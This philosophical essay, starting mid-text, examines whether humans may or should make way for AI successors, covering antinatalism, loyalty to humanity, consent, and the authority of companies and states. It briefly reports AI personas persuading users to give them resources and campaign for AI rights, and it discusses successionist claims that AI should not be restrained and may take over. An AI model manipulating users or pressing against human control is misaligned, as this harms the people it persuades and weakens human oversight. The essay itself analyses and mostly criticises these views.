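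Häyry asks whose needs will be frustrated, whether they accept this, and whether they can prevent it themselves. Other people have a duty to help only if those affected do not accept the frustration and cannot prevent it alone. If helping would frustrate someone else's basic needs, he postpones judgment until people have considered the case more fully.

When Häyry applies this to humanity as a whole, he finds no duty to die out. He thinks a unanimous decision to do so would be wise, because life will cause suffering for as long as there are people. But humanity would be helping itself, which he regards as prudence rather than duty. If humanity chooses to carry on, it has accepted its own suffering, so nobody may press a "Big Red Button" that would make everyone vanish.

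Häyry is stricter with couples. A child will suffer and will sometimes be unable to live as it chooses, and it cannot agree to this before it exists. He concludes that people have a strong prima facie duty not to have children, meaning one that holds unless something else outweighs it. But would-be parents also need to run their own lives, so he leaves the final verdict open.

These two conclusions are hard to reconcile. The needs of future children count against a couple who want a baby, but not against humanity as a whole when it decides to keep reproducing, as if it were accepting suffering only for itself. If the children's needs matter in one case, they should matter in both. Häyry could say that humanity also has a prima facie duty to stop reproducing, but that would bring him closer to the conclusion he was trying to avoid.

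Häyry's argument favours a world with no heirs of any kind. His theory does not support making way for happier successors, because it does not count their happiness. Artificial beings that could suffer, or could want a freedom they lacked, would raise the same objection as human children.

### How private choices add up

Most moral views allow each person to decide not to have children, but it does not follow that everyone may do so at once. Each of five doctors in a remote town has the right to retire when she likes, but if all five retire in the same week, patients could die. Each doctor would have acted within her rights, but they should still have talked to one another to prevent this.

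Something similar could happen as people stopped having children. The others in a village hardly notice if one couple has none, but if most couples have none, the school closes, the last nurse retires and the remaining children have nobody to play with. Each couple's decision makes life a little worse for those who remain, who may not have agreed to it. Still, it is hard to believe that a woman could owe her neighbours a child to staff their hospital. The neighbours have a better claim to preparation, such as savings or machines to care for the old, and people who planned a decline together would have a duty to provide it.

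If couples have one child because housing is expensive, the population shrinks just as fast as it would if they were making way for AI successors, but they haven't made a heroic sacrifice for those successors.

If today's 8.3 billion people decided to end humanity gradually by having one child per couple, each generation would be half the size of the one before. If we count everyone alive today as a single generation and assume a new one arrives every 30 years, about 8 million people would be left after 300 years and about 8,000 after 600. The line would end after about 33 generations, or nearly a thousand years.

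About 8.3 billion people would be born during that decline, as many as were alive when it began. They would make up 32 of the 33 generations, and none of them would have had a say in starting it. The people who made the choice would lose very little, because they could still look forward to centuries of readers, patients and heirs. By Scheffler's reasoning, those near the end would lose most. Each working generation would also have to support a retired generation twice its size.

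The founders therefore could not claim the last generation's sacrifice as their own. They also could not commit later generations to it, since each would have to decide again to have so few children. People born during the decline would have a choice, but a poor one if too few of them were left to rebuild a society.

If everyone stopped having children at once, the decision-makers would bear much more of the loss themselves than they would in a slow decline. But today's babies would be the last people on Earth, and no one would have consulted them. A sudden end could plainly leave them worse off, because they already exist. It is harder to say that a slow decline leaves the people born during it worse off, since they might not have existed without it.

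Both examples assume that everyone takes part. Suppose instead that 99 per cent of people have no children and 1 per cent refuse to join them. The 83 million refusers have three children per couple, and so do their descendants, so each generation is one and a half times as large as the last. To get back to 8.3 billion they need to grow a hundredfold, which takes

log(100) / log(1.5) ≈ 11.4 generations,

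or about 340 years. If only one person in 10,000 had refused, it would take about 680 years. Volunteers cannot end the species unless almost nobody holds out.

Their sacrifice could still help the successors. If the population would otherwise have stayed level, about 70 billion fewer people would be born over the first eleven generations, and successors could use the resources those people would have needed. But the volunteers would have to make sure the successors received those resources, which would otherwise go to the refusers' descendants.

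The volunteers could do better by winning converts. If more than a third of the refusers' children in each generation also chose to have no children, the refusers' numbers would fall too. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose founders came to America from England in 1774, were celibate and could grow only by taking in converts and orphans. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century, but only a handful remain today. The population of the United States, meanwhile, has grown from about 23 million in 1850 to more than 330 million.

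Shakers gave up having children to live a holy life, not to make room for anyone else. Joining was voluntary, but members had to promise celibacy, so a member who stayed celibate was keeping her promise. The sect also left something to people who were not its descendants. Collectors still buy Shaker furniture, and Aaron Copland used the Shaker song "Simple Gifts" in his ballet *Appalachian Spring*. Handfield would count this as some continuation of what the Shakers did, though few people who enjoy the tune have taken up the worship it was written for.

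## Benevolent aliens, and whether giving way on principle is admirable

A volunteer who steps aside for AI successors may harm nobody else and may benefit the successors a great deal. Some people would still think less of her, and might say that she was disloyal to her own kind or valued herself and other humans too little. Bernard Williams raised this suspicion in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay on whether people may favour humans simply because they are human. The essay ends with a thought experiment about visitors from space.

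### The visitors

Williams denies that there is any cosmic point of view, and he finds it unsurprising that humans matter more to us. The only other creatures we deal with now are animals, which cannot argue with us, so we only have to ask how we should treat them. Aliens clever enough to travel here would have their own ideas about how to treat us.

If the aliens come to destroy us, as in the film *Independence Day*, Williams finds the case fairly easy, because people will defend themselves. Robert Nozick suggested that anyone who claims a right to eat less intelligent animals must allow much more intelligent aliens to eat humans. Williams thinks it would be crazy to debate the aliens' rights if they proposed to eat us. He quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Max Stirner on being attacked by a tiger: "I defend against him not my right, but myself."

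Other visitors might be kind but revolting to us. Their faces might seem to be seething with worms, and they might want to live closely with us and peacefully make the world more disgusting by our standards. Humans and aliens could agree on every moral principle and still be unable to live together. Their best option might be to sign a non-aggression pact and keep their distance, in which case neither side would have to give way.

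A harder case involves good-looking, benevolent aliens who have been much more successful than us at running peaceful societies. They have found that they need to be in charge, and that too much cultural independence makes a society unstable. They would therefore painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. People would give up control and part of their way of life but stay alive.

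Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators, who would side with the aliens, and resisters, who would organise under slogans such as "Defend humanity". Joining the aliens might be sensible because we could not beat them, but Williams is interested in collaborators who would join on principle. These collaborators think that correct moral principles are ones any rational being could share, and that these principles support the aliens' plan.

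Finally, Williams imagines that fair-minded aliens study our history and conclude that nobody can reform us, so this part of the universe will not improve until humans are gone. He claims that the collaborators would find it hard to object to this conclusion, not that wise aliens would reach it. The collaborators have already dismissed attachment to humanity as a prejudice, and their reluctance to disappear might be another. He thinks "Which side are you on?" is then the only question left to ask.

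A collaborator has more grounds to object than Williams allows. The principles that any rational being could share might include a rule against killing innocent people to make the world better. She could then welcome the managers and fight the exterminators without appealing to being human. A utilitarian can't rely on such a rule, because enough good from the killing would outweigh it. The story is therefore a serious challenge to anyone who would step aside to increase total well-being, but a weaker one to people who believe in rights.

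### The higher court

Williams warns that hopes of self-improvement can lie close to self-hatred. Some people want to improve humanity until they could justify every part of its hold on the world before a higher court. He expects them either to deceive themselves that they have succeeded or to hate humanity, themselves included, when they see they never will.

The judge in this court resembles the "ideal observer", an imaginary being who knows everything and cares equally about everyone. Utilitarians such as Peter Singer use this figure to correct our bias towards those close to us. Williams thinks that taking on all the suffering in the world, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on it would destroy the planet. Singer replied that an ideal observer would also take account of happiness, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect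 him to want the world to end.

*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams against this reply. Grau thinks nobody could take on so much suffering and stay sane, and that feeling the world's pleasures too would be little consolation. He compares the ideal observer to Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who would refuse to create a happy world if it required torturing one child to death. But people can use an impartial standard without feeling what everyone feels, as a judge does when dividing compensation among a thousand accident victims.

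The charge of self-hatred is also disputed. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) discuss technologies that would improve human bodies and minds, and they see no reason why people who want to improve themselves must hate what they are now. A man who learns to control his temper, for example, may still like himself. But they are defending improvement, which they contrast with replacing human nature wholesale, and successionists have wholesale replacement in mind.

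Even replacement need not involve hatred. A violinist can give up her place in an orchestra to a better player without despising her own playing. Williams predicts hatred in people who judge humanity by an outside standard, but he offers no evidence that it usually follows. His warning is most plausible when no human could ever meet the standard.

### What loyalty might demand

Loyalty to humanity might permit, or even require, people to refuse to step aside. It may also be that giving way is permissible but shows a defect of character.

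Pugh and his co-authors describe a case that helps separate these claims. Two strangers are drowning on one side of a pier and your brother on the other, and you can reach only one side in time. Most people think you may save your brother, although you would normally have to save two people instead of one. If you had promised your mother to look after him in the water, you might be required to save him. If you saved the strangers because there were two of them, and felt no regret, you might have done nothing wrong, but your friends might wonder how much you cared about your brother.

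Stepping aside can be a heroic sacrifice only if loyalty permits people to refuse but doesn't require them to. If loyalty requires refusal, anyone who gives way does wrong. If giving way shows a defect of character, it might still do more good than refusing, but people would have reason to pity or distrust the volunteer rather than admire her.

Williams does not distinguish these claims. He mainly argues that loyalty to one's species is a coherent ethical idea that people already use. When we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we try to rescue them without asking what they are like. This supports the view that we may favour humans. His remarks about self-hatred suggest that the collaborators have something wrong with them, but he never argues that they break a duty.

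Grau's reading of Williams leaves more room for heroism. He takes Williams to show that being human is one legitimate moral consideration among others, but he does not try to settle how much it counts. He also allows that a non-human's moral status could equal or exceed a human's. Someone who accepts all this can feel the pull of loyalty and still decide, without shame, that the successor's claim is stronger.

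It would be hard to show that loyalty requires refusing to give way. An officer who goes over to the enemy breaks an oath, but nobody swears an oath to humanity. A son may owe loyalty to the parents who brought him up, even if he never promised it, but most humans have never done anything for him in particular.

The charge of disloyalty also depends on what a person gives away. Williams's collaborators would help the aliens rule or remove everyone, including the resisters. The charge is weaker against a woman who gives a successor only her own life or share of resources, because she leaves other people free to keep theirs.

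### Loyalty and prejudice

Critics of Williams deny that loyalty to humanity even permits people to refuse to make way. Singer popularised the word "speciesism". According to *Science and Speciesism*, he defined it as a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of other species. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer maintains that this bias resembles, in important respects, those behind racism and sexism. He would give equal consideration to comparable interests, regardless of species. On this view, loyalty to humans is no better a reason for refusing to make way than loyalty to white people would be.

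Williams thinks the comparison with racism fails. Racists who had to defend themselves claimed that their victims were less intelligent or less moral, which was false and self-serving, whereas people who give "she's a human being" as a reason usually feel no need to add anything. Williams admits that this might only show how deep the prejudice goes. But he asks why self-awareness or reason should matter if being human does not. If the answer is that we value them, he replies that we value being human too.

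Julian Savulescu, replying to Williams in 2010, called species membership arbitrary because it depends on genes or on which creatures can interbreed. He imagined discovering that half the human population was made of silicon instead of carbon, and thought we would not much care. Grau agrees that we probably wouldn't be bothered, because the ordinary idea of a human being is much older than genetics and the silicon people would, in his view, still count as human.

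Grau doesn't discuss what this implies for AI successors. If being human does not depend on what someone is made of, artificial beings who had grown up among people and shared their lives might count as human too, and making way for them would not be disloyal. Successors as strange to us as the visitors with worms in their faces would be harder to count as human.

In *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, Diamond (2018) argues that critics including Singer and Jeff McMahan have misunderstood Williams, and she connects his essay with his wider criticism of moral theories. Grau borrows an older example of hers, that we do not eat our dead. A corpse can't think or suffer, so we seem to be reluctant because it was a human being. McMahan has replied that either the custom casts doubt on his theory or his theory casts doubt on the custom. Diamond's example shows that people value humanity in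 its own right, but not how much this should count when a human and a thinking, feeling successor both need the same supply of energy.

In answer to Williams's final question, Singer wrote that if removing humans really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should reject the instinct to back our own tribe "right or wrong". The right and courageous thing would be to say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." But he thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever conclude that humans had to be removed.

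For Singer, people who gave way would be brave but would only be doing their duty, like Urmson's doctor in the plague-ridden city. Singer's slogan about the tribe is unfair to moderate loyalty. A mother can pay for her own son's education instead of a stranger's without thinking her son is entitled to steal.

Savulescu thinks we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. He adds that people could resist out of self-interest, much as a soldier might have good reason to desert even if he had a moral duty to die for his country. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether resistance could be morally justified. Scheffler's prerogative would serve Savulescu better than the appeal to self-interest, because it is a moral permission, so a resister who used it would not have to think of herself as a deserter.

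### A loyalty with limits

Pugh and his co-authors, who include Savulescu, are more sympathetic to loyalty, but think it can justify very little. They begin with Williams's burning building. If we heard that everyone inside was permanently unconscious, we would feel less urgency, which suggests that we care mostly about saving persons, meaning beings with abilities such as self-awareness and reason. They think someone who could save either a permanently unconscious human or a kindly alien who was a person should save the alien.

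If both the human and the alien are persons, Pugh and colleagues think it plausible that you may choose the human. They tentatively explain this by the fact that only other humans shared the history in which we developed the abilities that set us apart from other animals. They consider this a very weak reason, which applies only once we have met our duties to all persons. McMahan doubts that it is a reason at all, and says that if it is one, it would justify doing at most "marginally more" for humans.

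Suppose "marginally more" means that a rescuer may count one human life as much as 1.1 alien lives. Choosing between ten humans and eleven aliens, she could save either group, but she would have to save twelve aliens over ten humans. If loyalty only breaks ties, as Pugh and his co-authors suggest it might, she would have to save even eleven aliens over ten humans. By comparison, you may save your brother instead of two strangers.

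Loyalty this weak could not justify refusing successors who had far more to gain than humans had to lose. But it might help people whom the prerogative does not protect. An old man with no children, and no projects that will outlast him, loses nothing if machines replace humanity a century after his death, so he has no loss of his own to give extra weight. Loyalty would still give him a reason to prefer a human future, provided that future was about as good as the alternative.

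Some defenders of partiality would not go even this far. Pugh and his co-authors note that Scheffler doubts whether partiality for humanity makes sense on his own account of special relationships. According to Singer, Shelly Kagan suggests another reason to favour humans, which is that an individual's interests may count more if the typical adults of its species are persons. This would put humans above mice but on the same level as thinking aliens.

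Rescues are also a poor model for Williams's last case. In a fire, someone will die whatever the rescuer does, but Williams's aliens are in no danger, so a person who refuses to help them remove humanity isn't leaving anyone to die.

### An invading fleet

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks whether people should resist replacement even by successors who are conscious and care about art and philosophy. He begins by quoting a news report that the Google co-founder Larry Page, in a 2015 argument with Elon Musk, called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life.

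Alexander then imagines that scientists detect a huge alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably they have hopes and dreams too. He asks whether we should defeat them with a microbe or a computer virus if we could, and bets that even Page would side with the humans. He also thinks it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out her people.

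This comparison fits Williams's observation that many people distrust group loyalty in those who hold power but approve of it, up to a point, in those who do not. Humans have power over every other animal on Earth, so their loyalty to one another can look like the solidarity of a ruling class. If much more capable beings arrived, it would look more like the loyalty of a threatened minority.

Alexander appeals to basic rights to life, liberty and property, not to loyalty, and thinking aliens would presumably have these rights too. A resister who relies on them would also defend peaceful aliens against a human fleet, so she is not claiming that humans are special. The right to liberty would also count against Williams's managers if they reshaped people without their consent, even painlessly.

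A volunteer may waive such rights for herself and give up her property, or perhaps her life, without implying that the successors had any right to take them. This view leaves more room for heroic sacrifice than the view that loyalty requires her to refuse. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if the AI did not want to replace us by force.

He also argues that aliens who want to kill us are not as superior as they think. That is a fair reply to conquerors, but Williams's aliens believe that removing us will prevent greater injustice. A utilitarian might think them better than us for acting on that belief. Still, they did not first try leaving us alone on our own planet, which makes their claim that there was no alternative harder to believe.

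### Admirable and servile volunteers

Even if neither loyalty nor anyone's rights forbid a person to give way, there may still be something wrong with the attitude behind her doing so. Suppose Anna and Beth each give an artificial successor the same amount of energy, and it benefits equally from both gifts. Anna thinks she was entitled to keep the energy, but that the successor needed it more. Beth thinks someone like her has no business using energy that a cleverer being wants. Anna is generous, but Beth is servile because she does not believe the energy was hers to give.

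Believing one has a duty isn't in itself servile. Magda Trocmé and her neighbours thought they had to hide Jews from the Nazis, but they did not think their own lives were worthless. To tell a sense of duty from servility, we could ask what a volunteer would expect if the positions were reversed. Anna may believe that successors should have the energy because they gain ten thousand times as much from it. If she would also expect them to give way to her when she had more to gain, she is treating everyone's interests equally. Beth would be ashamed to accept a successor's share however badly she needed it, which suggests that she counts her own interests for less.

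Motive matters in a different way. Contempt for humanity need not break Heyd's condition on intention, but we admire sacrifices partly because the giver cares about what she gives up. A man who thinks humanity is worthless and hands his share of the future to machines is like someone who gives away a coat he was about to throw out. The coat may be just as useful to whoever gets it, and he may later miss it, but he didn't think he was giving up much. Williams's warning about self-hatred applies most strongly to him. It would not apply to a woman who was angry about human cruelty but still loved her friends, her city and its music, and gave up her share of them because she thought others would gain more.

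A volunteer also needs good reasons for thinking the successor worthy. Alexander would want to know whether artificial successors were conscious, whether they were distinct individuals, and whether they had anything like art or curiosity. People would still admire someone who looked into these questions carefully and got the answer wrong, just as they would admire a soldier who threw himself on a grenade that turned out to be a dud. They would admire the soldier less if he had been told it was a dud and ignored the information.

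It also matters who tells a volunteer that the successor is worthy. In Williams's story, the aliens who conclude that humans should go would themselves live in that part of the universe afterwards. The soldier's comrades, by contrast, do not explain to him why their lives are worth more than his. If the volunteer's main evidence comes from the successor, she is relying on the judgement of the party that stands to gain. Astral Codex Ten argues that making successors we could be proud of takes the same kind of work as making ones we could trust to decide humanity's fate. Until people have done that work, a successor's opinion that she should make way is a poor reason to do so, and she would be wise to ask someone else before giving up anything she could not get back.

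## A company, a government or a majority that decides for everyone

A person who volunteers to make way for an artificial successor gives up her own life or share of the world's resources, but a company that built the successor, or a government that allowed it, might give up everyone else's too. Some people who argue for succession today work in AI, and they are asking billions of other people to accept it.

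### What successionists propose

In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about creating a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy. Faggella told them that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch carrying its flame. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, we should let it.

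The attendees disagreed about what would happen to people. A biologist hoped that humans would merge with AI, which would then direct its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group to make it through, though. A researcher from a large AI company did not mind if no humans survived. He said AI had learned from human writing, so in a sense the human spirit would live on.

The select few in the biologist's plan would sacrifice nothing, because they would gain from the merger while it harmed everyone else. The researcher would at least lose his own life, but he offers other people little consolation, because preserving some of what they leave behind would hardly make killing them less wrong.

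### Duty, fate and choice

Some successionists present replacement as a duty. In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), the philosopher Dietrich argued that humans are causing a mass extinction of other species, and that child abuse, rape and other evils have evolutionary causes that education can't remove. If we could put the best of ourselves into machines, he wrote, "then morally we should", and afterwards we should leave. Evolution may well have contributed to human violence, but laws and upbringing clearly matter too, since Japan's murder rate is a small fraction of that of the United States. Dietrich's remedy would also replace the victims of these crimes along with the people who commit them.

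In a passage that Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the roboticist Hans Moravec describes future machines as our "mind children" and as ourselves in a more potent form. He says we ought to give them every advantage and bow out when we can no longer contribute. Parents owe their children a great deal, but they do not owe them an early death, and they cannot promise them what belongs to other people.

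Faggella's language also suggests that successors have a claim on us. In *Joscha Bach*, the notes to an episode of his podcast, he writes of posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future". Google's Larry Page reportedly thought it would be wrong to restrain digital minds. A duty not to restrain them seems milder than Dietrich's duty to leave, but it could be just as bad for people if the minds turned out to be hostile.

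Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, mostly treats succession as fate. He gave four reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
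4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that either AI or technologically augmented humans will inevitably take over. His first reason is weaker than it looks, because countries can agree to stop doing one thing without sharing a view of the world. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI is worth far more money than those chemicals were, so an agreement to limit it would be harder to reach, but that does not make it impossible.

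If succession were certain whatever anyone did, nobody could have a duty to bring it about or be a hero for allowing it, because both require an alternative. Certainty wouldn't be a reason to hurry either, just as the certainty of death doesn't oblige anyone to die sooner. This is a problem for Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. According to Vox, he describes the movement as having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, but he also wants people to help it along.

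Sutton also told Patel that people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear, and that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". If people can refuse the change, it is hard to see how it can be inevitable. Perhaps he means that nobody would have to take part, but the world would change anyway. Similarly, nobody had to buy a car, but people who never did still had to live with the traffic.

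Elsewhere Sutton comes closer to claiming a duty. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and that humans should not resist their rise. When a *Wall Street Journal* writer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that if we really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK" (reprinted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*). A person can believe that slavery is wrong without accepting that freed slaves may kill everyone, so Sutton's objection to enslaving AIs gives little support to letting them wipe out humanity.

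### How many people agree

Surveys of AI researchers have tended to ask how likely a catastrophe is, not whether it would be acceptable. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the research group AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Half put the probability at 5 per cent or more, but that answer doesn't show whether a researcher is horrified by the prospect or looks forward to it.

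Evidence about how widely people accept succession is mainly anecdotal. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he often hears AI researchers say people should get out of AI's way. He thinks few people believe this, but that those who do hold very influential positions. Vox says the view is not fringe, but that the average person would probably find it repugnant. At the symposium, Faggella told Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who wanted AI to remain a tool, that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

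### The soldier and the officer

In Urmson's example, a soldier throws himself on a grenade and saves his five comrades. If an officer had pushed him onto it instead, the outcome would have been the same, but the officer would not have been a hero, because he would have given up nothing.

Most people would call the push murder. A strict utilitarian might approve of it if it were the only way to save the five, but even she should not call it generous. Generosity means giving up something of your own, and the soldier's life does not belong to the officer.

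Suppose the officer grabs the soldier and they fall on the grenade together. The officer has sacrificed his own life, but he has also taken the soldier's. Successionists who expect to die along with everyone else would be in the same position. They are not hypocrites, but their willingness to die does not give them a right to decide for other people.

An emergency can justify taking what belongs to someone else. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into a locked cabin and burn the chairs to keep a stranger alive, but she owes the owner for the chairs, and the stranger should thank them both. When there is no such emergency, anyone who receives stolen goods should return them. If AI successors were as moral as their admirers hope, they would therefore have good reason to give back a planet that rulers had handed over without asking the people they ruled, although there might be no humans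 left by then to receive it.

### Who has the right to give it

AI companies have the most direct power over whether successors appear. In notes on a podcast interview, Qureshi reports the argument that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs may determine decisions for all of civilisation. But a company has authority only over its own money, machines and staff. Even if all 5,000 employees of an AI company agreed to die for a successor, the roughly 8.3 billion people outside the company would not have agreed.

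A developer could also risk other people's lives without intending to kill anyone. A developer who thinks replacement would be acceptable has less reason to guard against it, and might take risks that others would refuse. A 5 per cent chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to 415 million deaths on average. This differs from the small risks that drivers impose on one another, because nearly everyone benefits from the roads and no single driver can kill everyone.

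Governments have wider powers. They can conscript soldiers and order them to hold a bridge when most will probably die. The usual justification is that the soldiers are defending a community they and their families belong to. A government that sacrificed its citizens for artificial successors would be using that power for someone else's benefit. It would also have no authority over foreigners, who make up more than four-fifths of humanity even for the most populous country.

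Governments have a better claim to decide about resources. If a country needs a dam, its government may force villagers to leave the valley, provided it compensates them and finds them somewhere decent to live, but it may not drown those who refuse to go. By the same reasoning, a government might be entitled to tax its citizens to provide energy for digital minds, as it taxes them to help people abroad, but not so heavily that the citizens are left without enough to live on.

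Even a nearly unanimous vote would not solve the problem. If 99.9 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people voted to make way for successors, 8.3 million people, roughly the population of New York City, would still have voted against it. Majority rule works well when people need a common decision, such as which side of the road to drive on, and when the losers can try again at the next election, which they could not do after a vote for extinction.

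The majority would not need the dissenters' lives. Those who voted in favour could give up their own shares and leave the other 8.3 million people alone. The dissenters could live on a thousandth of the Earth's land, about 149,000 square kilometres, and leave the other 99.9 per cent to the successors. That is roughly the area of Bangladesh, which has about twenty times as many people. Each dissenter could therefore refuse for herself without stopping anyone else from giving up their share.

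That answer fails if the successors need something that people cannot divide. Suppose they could run efficiently only by cooling the whole planet until crops stopped growing. Nobody could accept that change for herself alone, and the dissenters would block it. This may seem unfair to a large majority, but disappointing people who want to help is less serious than starving the dissenters.

Even a unanimous vote would leave out children and people with severe dementia. About a quarter of humanity is under fifteen, so if 99.9 per cent of everyone older voted yes, they would still make up only about three-quarters of the people affected.

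Parents decide many things for their children, but they are supposed to act for the children's good. In 1972 a Connecticut court let a couple donate a kidney from one of their seven-year-old twins to the other, who would otherwise probably have died. The court accepted evidence that the healthy twin would benefit from her sister's survival. It is hard to imagine a comparable argument for giving up a child's life for an artificial being she has never met. If parents may not give up their own child's life in this way, they cannot give a company or a state the power to do it.

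People who are never born cannot consent either, but a couple who choose not to have children take no life from anyone. A government that sterilised the couple to make room for AI successors would take that choice from two people who exist and could have been asked.

### Agreement that does not count

People can agree to something without consenting to it, as when a man signs away his house at gunpoint. Economic pressure is harder to judge, because people often take dull jobs for the money and we still hold them to their contracts. But suppose a company's machines had taken most people's work, and the company offered food only to those who agreed to have no children. Because the company had created the need that made people agree, it could not claim that they had stepped aside freely.

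Someone who agrees because of a lie has not properly consented either. A patient has not donated her healthy kidney if she let a surgeon remove it because he falsely told her it was cancerous. Similarly, if a company persuaded people to make way for machines by assuring them, without good evidence, that the machines were conscious, it would have obtained their agreement by deception. A volunteer who made an honest mistake would not have been deceived, but anyone who knew of the mistake would have a duty to tell her before she acted.

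Claims that succession is inevitable can also distort consent. A woman who would never give up her land to a successor might sell it if she believed she would lose it anyway and could at least get a good price. If resistance could succeed, she has agreed to a sale she would have refused had she known. If enough people believe the prediction, their belief alone may make it come true.

AI itself could persuade people to accept AI successors. Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, points out that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, an early and comparatively weak system, persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. He warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. A system that could talk almost anyone into anything would win a vote on its own succession, but the result would be very little evidence of what people had wanted beforehand or whether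 they were right to want it.

### How much a state or company must give

Collins argues in *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?* that states, companies and charities cannot object that a sacrifice is too much to ask, though individuals often can. These organizations are collective agents, which means they have a procedure for reaching decisions as a group and their members are committed, at least to some degree, to abiding by the results. The group's decisions can differ from what any member would choose alone. For example, a gallery might keep showing contemporary art as a compromise even though each of its curators would prefer to show something older.

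Collins argues that an obligation can be too demanding for a group's members without being too demanding for the group itself. She imagines an organisation whose only goal is justice and whose staff have no time left for their own lives. The staff may have a good complaint, but the organisation does not, because their extra work serves its goal. She therefore treats the staff, in their private lives, as third parties affected by the organisation's work.

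A group might instead complain that an obligation would frustrate its deepest preferences, as an oil company might if it had to stop selling oil. Collins considers several reasons for protecting individuals' deepest preferences and finds that none extends to groups. One reason, from the philosopher Garrett Cullity, is that you should help me get in touch with a long-lost friend if you easily can, which suggests that I may spend time on such friendships myself. But we do not usually think that companies must help one another with their projects. Another reason is fairness, since people might keep most of what they care about if everybody did their share of good. But fairness might require all oil companies to stop selling oil.

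Collins argues that Scheffler's prerogative does not protect groups either, because individuals develop their projects and convictions at least partly for themselves, while founders impose a decision-making procedure on a group from outside. This reason is less convincing for an old state, whose citizens may have rewritten its constitution many times since the founders died. But Collins also notes that almost all philosophers who write about groups think only individuals matter for their own sake. If they are right, a state's survival matters only because of what the state does for people, and the state has no life of its own to give extra weight to.

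A group can still lack an obligation because it is unable to meet it. For example, a basketball team that decides everything by consensus cannot turn into a knitting circle overnight, so it cannot have an obligation to knit blankets by tomorrow. But given time, most groups can change their aims and rules. Collins thinks ExxonMobil could probably move entirely into sustainable energy. She also says that if the mafia is able to disband itself in the long run, we should demand that it does.

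On Collins's argument, M in Scheffler's formula would be zero for a state, however large it was for each citizen. She does not discuss AI successors, but her argument implies that if a state could do more good by dissolving itself and letting them use its offices, archives and computers, it could not object that it would cease to exist. Czechoslovakia ceased to exist at the end of 1992, after its parliament voted to dissolve it, and some 15 million people carried on with their lives in two new countries.

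Collins allows that an obligation may lapse if meeting it would harm third parties too much, but she does not say how much is too much. Suppose a state could give successors the farmland that feeds a million people. Those people would starve, but the successors would gain the equivalent of 12 billion human lives. If the deaths are simply weighed against the gain, the obligation remains. The million people are protected only if they have a right that the state may not override merely because others would gain more.

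Her argument also applies to AI companies that say stopping would harm them too much. A company's owners and employees might suffer if it abandoned a dangerous product, and their losses count. But the company has no further complaint of its own on the grounds that it was founded to build AI and would go out of business.

Artificial successors might be in a similar position to groups. If engineers chose a digital mind's goals and how it makes decisions, they would have imposed its agency from outside, much as founders do with a company. Collins's reason for denying groups a prerogative would then also apply to the successor, and people could ask it to make much greater sacrifices than they would have to make themselves. A conscious successor could reply that, unlike a company, it has a life that matters for its own sake.

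### Whether a group can be heroic

If a group may never refuse to do good because of its own losses, it is hard to see how it could go beyond its duty by accepting them. It would have to do more good whenever it could do so without wronging anyone. Yet in 1987 the drug company Merck announced that it would give away its treatment for river blindness to everyone who needed it, for as long as they needed it. Many people think this was more than anyone could have demanded of a business.

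In the bachelor's thesis *A non-summativist foundation for collective supererogation*, Ocampo (2025) argues that groups can perform supererogatory acts. Ocampo rejects summativism, the view that what a group does is just the sum of what its members do, and grounds a group's supererogatory acts in the capacities it has as a system. The act must also not fulfil any of the group's obligations, including those that come with its role.

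Merck might meet these conditions. Following Benn, one could also say that it did more than its share of a task governments and other companies could have helped with. Its shareholders bore some of the cost, but they had chosen to invest in a company whose managers made such decisions, and any who objected could sell their shares. A company could be similarly generous to digital minds by giving them computing power it had no duty to give.

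Ocampo's conditions are much harder for a state to meet if it makes way for successors at its citizens' expense. A state's main duty is to protect its citizens, so a gift that broke this duty would fall short of what the state owed rather than going beyond it. States could still act heroically with what their citizens had freely let them use. If every adult in a small country voted to spend a tenth of the country's income on rescuing endangered artificial minds, and they protected their children from hardship, it would be natural to admire the country as well as its citizens.

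### Whether humanity can decide anything

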